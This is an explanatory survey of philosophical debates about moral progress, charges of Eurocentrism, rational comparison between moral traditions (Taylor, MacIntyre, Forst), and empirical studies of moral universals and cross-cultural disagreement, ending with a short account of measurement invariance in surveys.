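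Kitcher discusses the same problem under the name of false consciousness. His method starts from complaints, but in the extreme case nobody complains, so he recommends that societies periodically review restrictions on what some groups may aspire to, even if nobody has challenged them. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) contains a convincing objection. If moral problems exist only where somebody perceives one, Kitcher has no reason to recommend reviews where nobody does. He must either accept that such a society has no duty to change or admit that its arrangements are wrong for a reason that did not come from the conversation.

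Actual caste societies have seldom been so free of complaint. Ravidas, a poet who lived in northern India around the fifteenth century, came from a family of leather workers and belonged to one of the lowest castes. He imagined a city called Begampura ("without sorrow"), where nobody paid taxes and nobody ranked second or third. Complaints like his give functionalists grounds for criticising caste in India. But rulers who suppress complaints also keep them out of the historical record, so a historian who counts complaints may rate the most repressive societies as the most successful.

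### People outside the group

Norms that help a group work together can make it more dangerous to others. Loyalty, courage and obedience helped the Kwakiutl war party kill nine sleeping people. If the function of morality is to keep peace within a group, the raid may even have served that function by uniting the mourners.

Kitcher wants to extend concern to everyone, but Buchanan, in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical*, doubts that Kitcher's account allows it. Kitcher first describes the function of morality as remedying altruism failures *in order to avoid their social costs*, but at other times simply as remedying altruism failures. The two descriptions give different results when the victims cannot retaliate. A powerful empire that ignores the wishes of a distant, weak people may suffer no social cost, so by the first description its morality is working properly. By the second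 it is failing, but then the function includes a concern for other people's wishes for their own sake, which the early bands had no need to extend to strangers.

Kitcher gives two arguments for the wider version. People all over the world now affect one another, as the members of a single band once did, so altruism failures have become more common and more dangerous. He also challenges anyone who would ignore some people's wishes to propose a fair way of choosing whose wishes to ignore. The first argument is persuasive about neighbours who can fight back or share a disease, and about nations that depend on the same climate. It is weaker for the people who most need protection, such as a small forest tribe whose land a rich country wants. The second will trouble someone who already wants to justify the exclusion to those he excludes, but a conqueror may not want to.

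### Whether a good procedure is itself progress

Kitcher and Jaeggi both define progress by the way a change comes about. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* examines this idea using Rawls's distinction between three kinds of procedure. Some procedures guarantee a result that is fair by an independent test. If one child cuts a cake and the others choose their slices first, the slices will be equal. Other procedures only make the right result likely. A criminal trial is meant to convict the guilty, but it can convict an innocent person even when everyone follows the rules. For the third kind, there is no independent test. If gamblers make fair bets, any resulting distribution of money is fair because the betting was fair.

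On one reading of Kitcher's 2021 book *Moral Progress*, a change is progressive because an ideal conversation would endorse it and later ones would keep it, and there is no further fact that the conversation could get wrong. In the same way, the result of a series of fair bets is fair because the bets were. Most people would instead compare a moral discussion to a trial, which is more likely to reach a good result if it is careful but can still go wrong.

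An important attraction of a purely procedural account is that nobody needs to know the moral truth before judging a change. But suppose that well-informed and sympathetic people, with everyone affected taking part, decided to bring back slavery. Most readers would conclude that something had gone wrong in the conversation, and they would be judging the procedure by their conviction about slavery. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* describes the related difficulty of explaining why a change matters in itself if the procedure that produced it exists only to make living with others easier. The paper leaves open whether a purely procedural account can succeed.

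The history of reform supports treating the procedure as a means, since no past reform came out of an ideal conversation. Kitcher admits that the debate over slavery was distorted and excluded the slaves, but he counts its outcome as progress because he thinks a better conversation would have endorsed it. People then have to work out what an imaginary group of well-informed and sympathetic people would conclude, and Firth's ideal observer raised the same difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson offers a less idealised method. She thinks that powerful people are often blind to the wrongs they commit and that better arguments rarely change this, so discussion has to be combined with protest, and sometimes with violent resistance. Her method explains better than Kitcher's how slaveholders came under pressure to reconsider. But mass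 movements have also fought to preserve slavery and segregation, so people still need a way to tell which movements are right.

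## Comparing traditions without a neutral standard

Most of the philosophers who have proposed standards of moral improvement worked in Europe or North America. Critics charge many of them with *Eurocentrism*, treating Europe's history and values as the standard for judging everyone else's. Hegel is the usual example. Besides treating Prussia as the highest stage of freedom, he claimed in his Berlin lectures of the 1820s that Africa had no history of its own and that Asian empires were fated to submit to Europeans.

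John Stuart Mill drew a practical conclusion from a similar ranking. *On Liberty* (1859) defends individual freedom against the state but excludes "backward states of society". Mill thought despotism a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aimed to improve them and succeeded. He had just retired after 35 years with the East India Company, which ruled much of India until 1858. One of his two examples of a suitable despot was Akbar, whom Sen cites as an early defender of religious freedom.

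In *Eurocentrism* (1989), the Egyptian economist Samir Amin criticised the Enlightenment idea of progress. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he charged its proponents with describing every major innovation in history as European, treating capitalist democracy as the ideal system and colonial rule as a means of spreading it, and attributing the poverty of poor countries to faults within those countries. The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano added that Europe did not reach its modern institutions by its own learning alone. It grew rich on the unpaid labour of Indigenous Americans and Africans, on their skills in mining and farming, and on American silver and potatoes. The American philosopher Thomas McCarthy traced how rankings of peoples as advanced or backward served to justify empire, though he hoped to repair the idea of human development, not abandon it.

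The Encyclopedia also attributes to the philosopher Charles Larmore the view that stories of progress are only instruments of "self-congratulation", which adds a motive to the resemblance problem. On this view, a spectator who watched human affairs from a great distance, with no interests or commitments, would see a series of random events. But such a spectator would also see no reason to prefer a good harvest to a famine, so the spectator's failure to see progress is not evidence against it.

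In *The End of Progress* (2016), the American philosopher Amy Allen makes this charge against critical theory, the school to which she and Jaeggi belong. Jürgen Habermas and some of his successors defend their standards partly by arguing that modern European institutions resulted from a long learning process. Allen finds this circular, because one needs the standards to recognise the process as learning. She would keep progress as a goal but stop using it to describe how Europe developed. Critical theorists could still fight for freedom and equality, but they should practise what she calls *unlearning*, examining how their own point of view arose until they hold it less rigidly.

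However, unlearning can also make moral beliefs worse. Many white Southerners of Calhoun's generation unlearned Jefferson's belief that slavery was a great wrong. Allen can answer that her commitment to freedom rules this out, but then that commitment, not unlearning, separates better changes from worse ones.

Giving up stories of progress might also have a drawback. Sauer and colleagues quote Moody-Adams, who thinks people must believe progress is possible for their moral efforts to have any point. The political theorist Catherine Lu thinks tragic stories can serve people in the postcolonial world better, because they show the powerful that nothing makes them safe from disaster and the powerless that any tyrant can be brought down. The two views are compatible, since people can believe progress is possible without believing that history so far has been a story of progress.

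### What the charge would prove

The charge of Eurocentrism, like other charges of cultural bias, can be about a standard's origin, its content or its use, and each version would prove something different if true.

An idea's suspect origin is mainly a reason to distrust the testimony of the person who proposed it. Mill earned his living working for the British company that governed India, so his confidence that Indians needed that kind of government is poor evidence that they did. To find out, we have to look at India itself, where millions of people died in the Bengal famine of 1770 while the Company went on collecting taxes.

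A standard is not culture-free if its content reflects only one culture's values. Enlightenment writers who judged societies only by their freedom, and so ranked those devoted to honour or loyalty as backward, are open to the objection that their standard was parochial in this way. But the critic still has to show that people in those societies had no reason to value freedom.

A moral standard can be right even if people use it to do harm. In 1889 King Leopold II of Belgium hosted an international conference in Brussels on suppressing the African slave trade, and he presented his private colony in the Congo as part of that campaign. His agents forced Congolese villagers to gather rubber and held their wives hostage until they delivered it. This is a strong reason to distrust conquerors who talk of improvement, but the slave trade was still wrong, and anyone who condemns Leopold for forced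 labour is applying the standard he abused. Buchanan and Powell add in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* that an improvement is less commendable if people cause unnecessary moral harm in achieving it, and that in extreme cases it might not count as moral progress at all.

### Starting from agreed cases

Critics also bring this charge against the common method of starting from changes that most people count as improvements, saying it takes the present order for granted. Jamieson's index is a list of such changes, and Buchanan and Powell also work from familiar cases. Sauer and colleagues name Eva Buddeberg and Kim Sterelny among the critics.

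The objection is strongest where only a narrow group agrees. Jamieson's index ranks hierarchical, paternalistic and warrior cultures as backward, and nobody asked their members to approve its criteria. The objection is much weaker when applied to the end of slavery. Those who agree that ending it was an improvement include the descendants of slaves, and Haiti, which former slaves founded in 1804, permanently banned slavery decades before Britain ended it in its colonies.

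Even when everyone accepts a case of moral improvement, philosophers may describe it in a biased way. Buchanan and Powell write that the British Empire abolished slavery without bloodshed, whereas abolition in the United States took a civil war that killed around 700,000 combatants. But tens of thousands of slaves in Jamaica rebelled at the end of 1831, and the colonial authorities executed more than 300 people. Parliament voted for abolition in 1833, partly because the revolt had made slavery look dangerous to maintain. A history that leaves out the rebels gives Parliament too much credit, which is the sort of error that Amin and Quijano criticized.

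Buchanan and Powell's main defence is that their account is provisional, so any item on their list may turn out not to be progress. For example, many people welcome the decline of the norm against unmarried women having children, but Buchanan and Powell think keeping it might be better overall in an unjust society that gives poor mothers little support.

Buchanan and Powell also explain where present judgements are likely to go wrong. They cite a letter, quoted by Alexis de Tocqueville, that a French aristocrat wrote to her daughter before the Revolution. She writes as a thoughtful grandmother, then mentions that the authorities had broken the leader of a local tax protest on the wheel and hanged thirteen others, and calls this "a fine example". Buchanan and Powell conclude that judgements of progress are more reliable in societies where people can question one another as equals.

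A defender of caste could make a parallel claim, that only people who grow up in a well-ordered hierarchy can appreciate it. Buchanan and Powell have the stronger claim because they describe a mechanism that anyone can check. A society that denies women an education gives them few chances to show their abilities, so they appear less able, which then seems to justify the rule. Admitting women to schools and universities showed that they did not lack ability. The defender of caste would need evidence of the same kind.

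### Taylor on moving from one view to another

Many people expect a moral argument to begin from criteria that both sides must accept and that are enough to settle the matter. Deep disputes rarely offer any, so people conclude that reason cannot settle them. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, in *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1989), thinks they expect the wrong kind of argument. Instead of measuring two views against an outside standard, one can ask whether the move from one to the other is a gain. He describes three ways to show that it is:

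1. The new view explains the old view's own difficulties better than the old view could.
2. The new view succeeds at something that the old view can neither explain nor dismiss.
3. The move itself removes an error, such as a contradiction, a confusion or the neglect of a relevant fact.

Taylor takes his example of explaining a rival's difficulties from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. Aristotelians held that nothing moves without a mover, and they searched in vain for whatever kept a cannonball going after it left the gun. In theories based on inertia, continued motion needs no explanation. Someone who accepts inertia can therefore explain both the cannonball's flight and why Aristotelians struggled to explain it, while an Aristotelian cannot give a similar account of theories based on inertia.

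Taylor uses the success of modern technology as an example of something the losing side could not dismiss. For the older philosophers of nature, to understand the world was to find one's proper place in a meaningful order, so a working machine proved little to them. But they also knew that understanding a thing can help people handle it, though they expected such practical knowledge to remain patchy and minor. When it grew into a vast and exact science, they could not explain it. Taylor says neither side could have won the debate before anyone had results.

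Taylor illustrates a change that removes an error with the example of Pete, an eldest son who bullies his family because he half believes that they owe him more than they owe his siblings. Once Pete sees this belief clearly, he rejects it. He knows he has improved without judging his old and new views by any theory of family life.

Taylor applies these ideas to punishment. In eighteenth-century France, crowds watched executioners torture criminals to death. The spectators knew pain was bad, but many thought a horrible crime disturbed an order joining society to the cosmos, and only a horrible punishment could repair it. People who no longer believe in such an order have lost the reason that outweighed the pain. Taylor concedes that this justifies abandoning such punishments only if they were right to give up the belief, and that other causes also played a part, some perhaps sinister.

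Taylor makes a similar argument about women. Opponents of equality usually granted that women were human beings and that this gave some reason to treat them as equals. But they claimed equality was impossible because the order of things forbade it or because women were less able. As people discredited these excuses, the opponents' position became harder to defend. Taylor does not suggest that argument alone changed women's status.

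Such arguments show only that one view is better than another, not that it is correct or how it compares with a third, so they yield a partial ordering of moral views. Because they start from something the opponent already accepts, they may also seem unable to justify radical reform. Mill complained that moralists who appeal to intuition keep morality from changing. Taylor replies that people's commitments are seldom fully explicit, and that much moral argument brings out what they had only half recognised.

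### MacIntyre on traditions in crisis

MacIntyre agrees with relativists that we cannot judge moral codes from a standpoint outside all of them. He thinks that people learn how to reason from a tradition, a community's long argument about what is true and good, and that there are "rationalities rather than rationality" (Lutz 2019, *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions*). But he argues that traditions can still be criticized, because a tradition can fail by its own standards.

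He calls such a failure an *epistemological crisis*. His first examples, in *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science* (1977), come from ordinary life. A man who believed that his employers valued him highly suddenly loses his job, and he no longer knows which of his beliefs about them to trust. Traditions face similar crises. *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) sets three requirements for resolving one:

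1. The members solve the problems that caused the crisis.
2. They explain why their earlier beliefs were open to that failure.
3. They show how the solution and the explanation fit into the longer story of their tradition.

If a tradition's adherents cannot solve its problems with their own resources, a rival tradition may be better equipped to solve them. *MacIntyre narrative rationality and faith* (2001) describes conversion in such a case as a move towards greater intelligibility rather than an irrational choice.

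The end of trial by ordeal in medieval Europe illustrates the steps. In an ordeal by hot iron, the accused carried a piece of glowing iron for a few paces, and the court treated a cleanly healing burn as God's sign of innocence. In the late twelfth century, the Paris theologian Peter the Chanter told of a pilgrim who failed an ordeal and was hanged for murdering his companion, who later came home alive. The ordeal had failed by Christian standards, since a just God would not condemn an innocent man.

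In 1215 a general council of the Western church forbade priests to bless ordeals by fire and water. Courts replaced the ordeals with juries in England and with witnesses and confessions elsewhere. Critics of the ordeal could explain the old mistake by saying that earlier Christians had been right that God is just but wrong to infer that he would announce verdicts on demand. This view fitted the tradition, because the Bible forbids people to put God to the test. Defenders of the ordeal could not give a comparable explanation of why a man had failed it when accused of murdering a companion who later returned alive.

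The reform also led to more torture. For serious crimes, courts in much of continental Europe required two eyewitnesses or a confession, and when they lacked witnesses they increasingly tortured suspects into confessing. The church had met all three of MacIntyre's requirements, yet an accused person in 1300 may well have been worse off than one in 1200. The requirements test whether a change makes sense to the people who adopt it, and those may not be the people it harms.

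MacIntyre does not think traditions always improve. He thinks the Catholic tradition declined after the thirteenth century, when leading thinkers replaced Thomas Aquinas's ideas with ones they considered better. He also denies that people who come through a crisis can claim to possess the whole truth, since another crisis may follow.

### Moody-Adams on concepts people already have

According to Moody-Adams, moral progress does not require new values. In *The Idea of Moral Progress* (1999), she describes progress in belief as a deeper grasp of moral concepts that people already have, such as justice, and progress in practice as building that understanding into institutions. For example, English judges had long understood rape as sex without consent, but they held that a wife gave permanent consent by marrying. In 1991 the House of Lords rejected this rule. The judges applied the idea of consent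 to wives as they already applied it to other women, without borrowing a foreign value or inventing a new one.

If every society improves through its own concepts, none needs a standard imported from Europe, but someone still has to decide which understanding of a concept is deeper. For example, in 1857 Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled that black Americans could not be citizens and presented this as the true meaning of the nation's founding documents. Justice Benjamin Curtis replied in his dissent that free black men could vote in five states when the Constitution was ratified.

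Moody-Adams's idea of *affected ignorance*, a refusal to learn what one could easily find out, helps with such cases. She thinks social movements can hold people to account for it. Taney's interpretation depended on leaving out a fact that Curtis's could include, so the move from Taney's view to Curtis's removed an error of the kind Taylor describes. The idea is less useful where both sides know all the facts but disagree about what justice requires.

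### When the losing side disagrees

People on the losing side of a moral change often refuse to see it as a gain. In *The Lost Cause* (1866), the Virginian journalist Edward Pollard described the American Civil War as a defeat for the South but not for its principles. Taylor and MacIntyre can reply that the test is whether the losers' own commitments should have led them to concede. That is a reasonable test, but whoever decides what those commitments imply is usually on the winning side.

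Critics of MacIntyre raise a related objection. Either he judges traditions by a standard that belongs to none of them, which contradicts his view of reason, or he uses his own tradition's standard, which other people are free to ignore. *In defense of the rationality of traditions* (Seipel, 2015) argues that this objection is mistaken. One answer is that a tradition in crisis recognises its failure by its own standards, so no outside standard is needed. This works for traditions that care about resolving their contradictions, but a community that treats contradictions as sacred mysteries could live with them indefinitely.

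Taylor discusses a harder case, Berber tribesmen who may think themselves obliged to kill a kinswoman who has "lost" her honour. If they regard their own idea of honour as final and every foreign idea of it as depravity, argument is useless. But if they notice that societies define honour differently, they can ask what true honour is and how much they should sacrifice for it. Taylor calls this step a gain in knowledge, even if it makes people unhappier, because their way of life really is only one among many. He is right, but the step does not commit anyone to a particular answer, and some of the tribesmen might think it over and keep the old rule.

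Conversions also run in both directions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* describes how MacIntyre's work led him to reject Marxism and turn to Aristotle's ethics. He became a Catholic in the 1980s and defended the philosophy of Aquinas. The English philosopher Anthony Kenny, who also knew Aquinas's work thoroughly, gave up the Catholic priesthood in 1963 and became an agnostic. Each could describe his change of view as the removal of an error. This is a serious problem for Taylor's examples of people like Pete, since a new recruit to a cult may feel the same relief at seeing clearly. One such story may still be better than the other, but comparing them requires examining the reasons in each, because the feeling of having escaped from confusion doesn't show which is better.

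Two traditions may also have too little in common for either to explain the other's failures. Philip Quinn described *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* as in effect a tale of three cities, Athens, Rome and Edinburgh. The traditions in it could argue because they had borrowed from one another for centuries. By contrast, according to Sim's *Categories and Commensurability in Confucius and Aristotle* (2009), MacIntyre considers the Confucian and Aristotelian traditions incommensurable because each has its own standards of interpretation.

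History suggests the barrier is lower than that. In 1607 Xu Guangqi, a Confucian scholar and official who had become a Christian, worked with the Jesuit Matteo Ricci to publish a Chinese translation of part of Euclid's geometry. Xu thought Christianity could supplement Confucian teaching, and MacIntyre's own theory describes this sort of borrowing.

The best judges for MacIntyre's method are people like Xu, who belong to two traditions. *More about MacIntyre* (2006) retells his example of someone in Ireland in 1700 who lives among both the native Irish and the English plantation owners. The Irish call a northern city Doire Colmcille, after the saint said to have founded a monastery there. The English call it Londonderry, after the London companies that paid for their settlement. Each name implies a view about whose city it is. Under colonial rule, the people who know both languages are usually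 the colonised, because they have to learn their rulers' language and their rulers seldom learn theirs. They are therefore better placed to compare the two ways of life than Hegel was to compare Europe with Asia, which he knew only from European books.

These methods assess moves from one tradition to another, so they cannot rank traditions that never met, such as those of Athens in the fifth century BC and Peru in the fifteenth century AD. When one people conquers another, practices change without an argument between them. Hernán Cortés thought that the Aztecs worshipped the devil, and his conquest ended their human sacrifices without answering whatever reasons they had. Taylor admits that people today understand very little about the place of sacrifice in Aztec life. He suggests that reason might still show the practice to be wrong by undermining the beliefs about the cosmos that supported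 it, but he does not claim that reason could settle every such dispute.

### Forst and the demand for justification

Rainer Forst, a Frankfurt philosopher whose work Allen criticises, starts from people who ask by what right others rule them. He holds that everyone has a basic right to such a justification. Rulers must offer reasons that the people they rule could accept as equals, and may not claim for themselves what they deny to others. By this standard, a society improves as it removes arrangements that nobody can justify to the people who live under them. Since those people must have a say in what counts as progress, an empire cannot impose it on them.

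Forst denies that this demand is unique to Europe. People who resisted European empires made it, and so do critics of Eurocentrism when they ask what entitled Europe to judge everyone else. It is also far older than the Enlightenment. In 209 BC, heavy rain delayed Chen Sheng, a Chinese farm labourer, and several hundred other conscripts on their march to a frontier post. The penalty for arriving late was death. The historian Sima Qian records that Chen urged the others to rebel, asking whether kings and nobles were born to their rank.

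Allen objects that Forst's account of reason comes from Kant and is more European than he admits. The example of Chen Sheng partly supports each of them. It shows that people far from Europe demanded that rulers justify their power, but not that they thought rulers owed reasons to everyone as an equal. Chen soon made himself king and, according to Sima Qian, executed an old friend from his days as a labourer for talking too freely about his past. Forst can reply that Chen's subjects were entitled to ask him the question he had asked about the nobles, and that he could not consistently refuse to answer. But a king who claimed that heaven had chosen him would have had an answer. To reject it, Forst has to argue that people need not accept reasons they cannot share.

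## Whether all societies share some values

Forst's test works only if people on both sides of a dispute could accept some of the same reasons. If all societies share some basic values, those values could provide such reasons, and a critic could compare two societies without relying on the values of only one. Realists could treat the agreement as a sign of moral truth, and functionalists as a sign that morality serves the same function everywhere. If societies disagree about basic values even when they agree about the facts, relativism becomes much easier to defend. Nussbaum's shared spheres of experience do not settle whether societies share values, because two societies can face the same question and give opposite answers.

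The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that very deep disagreement was impossible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that translators have to assume that speakers of another language agree with them about most things. If a people seemed to hold dozens of false beliefs about trees, the translator had probably mistaken some other word for "tree". Davidson thought the same was true of moral words. But people differ greatly over what is amusing, and nobody concludes that the word has been mistranslated. If moral words are more like "amusing" than like "tree", only evidence can show how much people agree about morality.

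### Seven values in sixty societies

Oliver Scott Curry, who thinks the function of morality is cooperation, used game theory to predict which values every society should share. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and in many such situations everyone can gain. Two men who want the same deer, for example, both do better if they display their strength and the weaker one gives way than if they fight. Curry therefore expects people to admire both bravery and deference. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, list seven such problems and the value that each should produce:

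| Problem | Value | Societies with recorded approval (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing resources among relatives | Helping family | 47 |
| Working together for mutual benefit | Helping one's group | 44 |
| Keeping cheats from exploiting an exchange | Reciprocity | 43 |
| Settling a contest by showing strength | Bravery | 32 |
| Settling a contest by giving way | Respect for superiors | 35 |
| Dividing something that several people want | Fairness | 9 |
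| Deciding who keeps a thing | Respect for property | 54 |

They tested the prediction on the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies indexed by subject. They used a stratified random sample of 60 societies from six regions of the world. The archive has at least 1,200 pages on each society, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived in each for more than a year. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 works, the oldest from 1704. Two of the authors read every paragraph and noted whether it presented any of the seven kinds of behaviour as morally good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant.

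Of the 962 observations, 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire a man for stealing openly because it showed he did not fear his victims. But seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk recorded approval of respect for property.

That is strong evidence against Prinz's claim that examples of moral universals are hard to find, but weaker evidence that every society holds all seven values. Ethnographers had recorded an average of 4.4 of the values per society, and only one each for the Somali and the Khasi of north-east India. Curry and colleagues treat an unrecorded value as missing evidence, not as evidence that the society lacked it. They point out that societies with more paragraphs in the archive also tended to have more recorded values. But the correlation was 0.43, so the number of paragraphs accounts for only about 18 per cent of the variation,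 and some societies may really have lacked some of the values.

Treating gaps in the historical record as evidence that a belief was absent can mislead researchers. In 2019 Whitehouse and colleagues published a study in *Nature* of whether belief in moralising gods came before or after the rise of large societies. They had counted such gaps as showing that people lacked these beliefs, and they retracted the paper in 2021 after critics objected. *Gods are watching and so what?* warns that missing data, unrepresentative samples and dated coding schemes affect this kind of research generally.

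### The ethnographers' categories

The coding rules made approval easy to find. The mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as a sign that people thought these things good, though an ethnographer might use either phrase without meaning to report a moral judgement. Before discussing their differences, the independent reader and the authors scored 0.14 for agreement on fairness, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score was low because the independent reader had counted every kind of sharing as fairness. They never disagreed about whether a paragraph was favourable or unfavourable.

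A more serious problem is that the values are defined broadly. Reciprocity included both seeking revenge for an injury and forgiving people who apologise, so a society that admired vendettas and one that admired mercy could both count as valuing it. Curry and colleagues also report earlier cross-cultural data in which 48 of 80 societies prescribed taking revenge. The British philosopher Philippa Foot argued that not just anything could count as courage, which limits how far people can disagree about it. But warriors and pacifists can both value courage in a broad sense, such as Nussbaum's thin definition, and still admire very different acts.

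Ethnographers can also disagree about the same people. *Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) quotes one who wrote that the Navajo expect people to repay every debt and another who wrote that they recognise no moral obligation to reciprocate. A reader of only one account would get a misleadingly simple picture.

Another difficulty is that societies may have learned their shared values from one another. Researchers call this Galton's problem, after the statistician Francis Galton, who raised it in 1888 when the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs among some 350 peoples. Curry and colleagues used a sample that reduces the problem but does not remove it. Seven of their eleven societies in the region around the Mediterranean, including the Kurds, the Somali and the Hausa of West Africa, are mostly Muslim, so they may agree partly because they share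 a religion. This weakens the claim that the problems of cooperation produced the same values independently. It matters less for the idea of a common basis for comparison, since people who learned a value from their neighbours still hold it.

The seven values may also leave out much of what people consider moral. In a comment on the 2019 paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom points to sex and the treatment of the dead, and doubts that cooperation explains why people condemn a man for having sex with a pig. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* questions whether current theories cover the full range of moral concerns in non-Western societies. Curry replies that some of these concerns may turn out to be about cooperation, such as rules about corpses that protect the living from disease. But if the list is incomplete, two societies could agree on all seven values and still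 differ over matters both consider important.

### Counting words in 256 societies

Alfano, Cheong and Curry extended the test to the whole archive. They compiled lists of words associated with keeping or breaking each of the seven rules, such as "clan" for family and "gallant" for bravery, and had a computer count them in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics from 256 societies. From these counts, they estimated that fairness was present in 47 per cent of the societies and each of the other six values in at least 74 per cent.

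These estimates add less than the larger sample suggests. The program agreed with the earlier human readers about 80 per cent of the time, but most paragraphs don't mention any given value, so a program that always answered "absent" would have done better. For family values, human readers found 138 relevant paragraphs among 2,436. The program found 110 of them and wrongly flagged 469 others. It also could not distinguish praise from condemnation, because "helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" contain the same family words. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge these limits and argue that the program probably overestimates by a similar amount in the new societies, which would make the true figures similar too.

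Alfano and colleagues' reading of individual passages is more informative. The !Kung of southern Africa did not value fighting and admired healers, so they lacked the warrior's kind of bravery. Bedouin took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle, and Pashtun parents in northern Pakistan encouraged children to steal as a sign of self-reliance. Alfano and colleagues interpret such cases as one cooperative value overriding another. That may be right, but if the theory can explain every apparent counter-example this way, it is hard to see what would refute it.

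Experiments avoid the problem of old ethnographies. In *Homo cooperans* (2026), 101,123 people in 125 countries played a two-player game for real stakes, and about two-thirds chose to cooperate. Their choices depended partly on what they thought others ought to do, more strongly in some countries than in others. The game shows that cooperation is common worldwide, but someone may cooperate without thinking it a moral duty.

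### Disagreement that outlasts the facts

To show that two societies differ in their values, a researcher has to rule out other explanations for their disagreement. The societies may share a value but face different circumstances, like the Inuit families who could not feed every child. They may have different factual beliefs, use the same word for different acts, or be defending their own interests. Researchers can check for these by asking both groups about the facts and having them judge the same imaginary case, one in which neither has a stake. They can also look at whether the disagreement fades once the societies' circumstances become alike. A disagreement that remains after these checks is probably about values, although a hidden difference of belief is always possible.

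Brandt applied the first check to the Hopi children's game with captured birds. His informants knew that birds feel pain, and they did not expect the birds to be rewarded in an afterlife. He concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had a "basic difference of attitude". Moody-Adams doubts that an outsider could establish this, because the meaning of an act depends on its cultural setting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* answers that if observation and interviews are so unreliable, nobody can cite them as evidence of agreement either. A simpler worry is that Brandt was comparing a Hopi custom with the ideals of educated Americans. Plenty of white American boys of the time shot sparrows with air guns, and many adults saw little wrong with that.

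Brandt's successors looked for disagreements that psychologists could test. The philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias rely mainly on research by Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who studied violence and honour in the United States in the 1990s. In one experiment, Nisbett and Cohen wrote to hundreds of employers in the name of a job applicant. In some letters he admitted to killing a man who had boasted in a bar of sleeping with his fiancée, and in others to stealing cars when his family needed money. In the 112 replies, southern employers were more sympathetic to the killer than northern employers were, but the two groups did not differ over the thief. In another experiment, a man bumped into white male students in a corridor and swore at them. Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose more than twice as much in southerners as in northerners.

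Doris and Plakias argue that this disagreement can't be explained away in any of the usual ways. Northerners and southerners agree about what an insult is. Southerners don't make exceptions for themselves, since they would let other men defend their honour too, and there is no evidence that they reason less well. Doris and Plakias infer that many moral disagreements would continue even among fully informed and impartial people, which is a problem for realists who expect such people to agree.

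The evidence does not fully support their conclusion. A rise in cortisol is not a moral judgement, and an employer may forgive a killing without thinking it right. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, reports that several critics think the two regions may differ only in how readily they excuse violence. Nisbett and Cohen's own explanation also offers realists some support. They think honour cultures grew up among herders, who needed a reputation for violence to deter thieves because their animals were easy to steal and they had no police. On that account, herders and farmers may have shared a wish for security but faced different dangers. But few southerners herd animals today and the police are available, so present circumstances do not explain why the attitude persists. *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* (2014) raises four objections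 to the deterrence theory and proposes a different account of honour.

In a second study that Doris and Plakias cite, researchers asked Chinese and American students about a town where a murder was about to set off a deadly ethnic riot. The authorities could prevent the riot by framing an innocent man. The Americans, all of European descent, tended to call this wrong, while the Chinese students tended to call it right. Both groups gave similar answers about whether the innocent man and the victims of a riot would suffer. Fitzpatrick observes that the Chinese students also tended to blame the townspeople for the man's punishment, which suggests that they cared about the wrong done to him but gave more weight to preventing the riot. He adds that people often make moral judgements quickly and without reflection, so their first answers may not show what they would conclude after careful thought.

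Surveys about runaway trolleys show a similar mixture. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people in 42 countries whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* summarises their finding that people in every country ranked three versions of the problem in the same order, but people in Eastern countries found the sacrifice less acceptable than people in Western ones did. The Chinese students' answers about the riot show the opposite pattern, so the evidence doesn't support a simple contrast between a West that protects individuals and an East that sacrifices them.

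Other disagreements concern whether a factor matters to moral judgement at all. In a 2016 study, Clark Barrett and colleagues compared eight small-scale societies with two Western ones. Whether a person had caused harm on purpose strongly affected moral judgements in some societies, including both Western ones, and had little or no effect in others. Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser found that rural Mayans in Chiapas, Mexico, did not judge harmful actions worse than equally harmful failures to act, whereas Mayans in a nearby city did. This contrast within one people suggests that way of life affects such judgements, though it does not show which judgement is correct.

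### Whether a question means the same everywhere

Surveys reach far more people than ethnographers can, but respondents in different countries may not understand a question in the same way. A survey has *measurement invariance* if people with the same underlying values tend to give the same answers wherever they live. Statisticians often test for this by assuming that a person's answer depends on the underlying value as follows:

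answer = τ + λ × value + error

Here λ is how strongly the answer reflects the value, and τ is the answer expected from someone whose value score is zero. Suppose a survey asks how justifiable divorce is, and two women in different countries both score 5 for commitment to personal freedom. λ is 1 in both countries, and τ is 1 in the first country. If divorce usually leaves women destitute in the second country, τ there might be −2. On average, the first woman will then answer 6 and the second will answer 3. A researcher who compared these answers would wrongly conclude that the women's values differ, when the gap comes from their circumstances.

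If the factor loadings (λ) are the same in every country, researchers can compare how a value relates to other things, such as education. To compare national averages, they also need the intercepts (τ) to be the same. Researchers test this by fitting the model once with λ and τ free to vary between countries and once with both held equal. If the second version fits the data much worse, the averages are not safely comparable.

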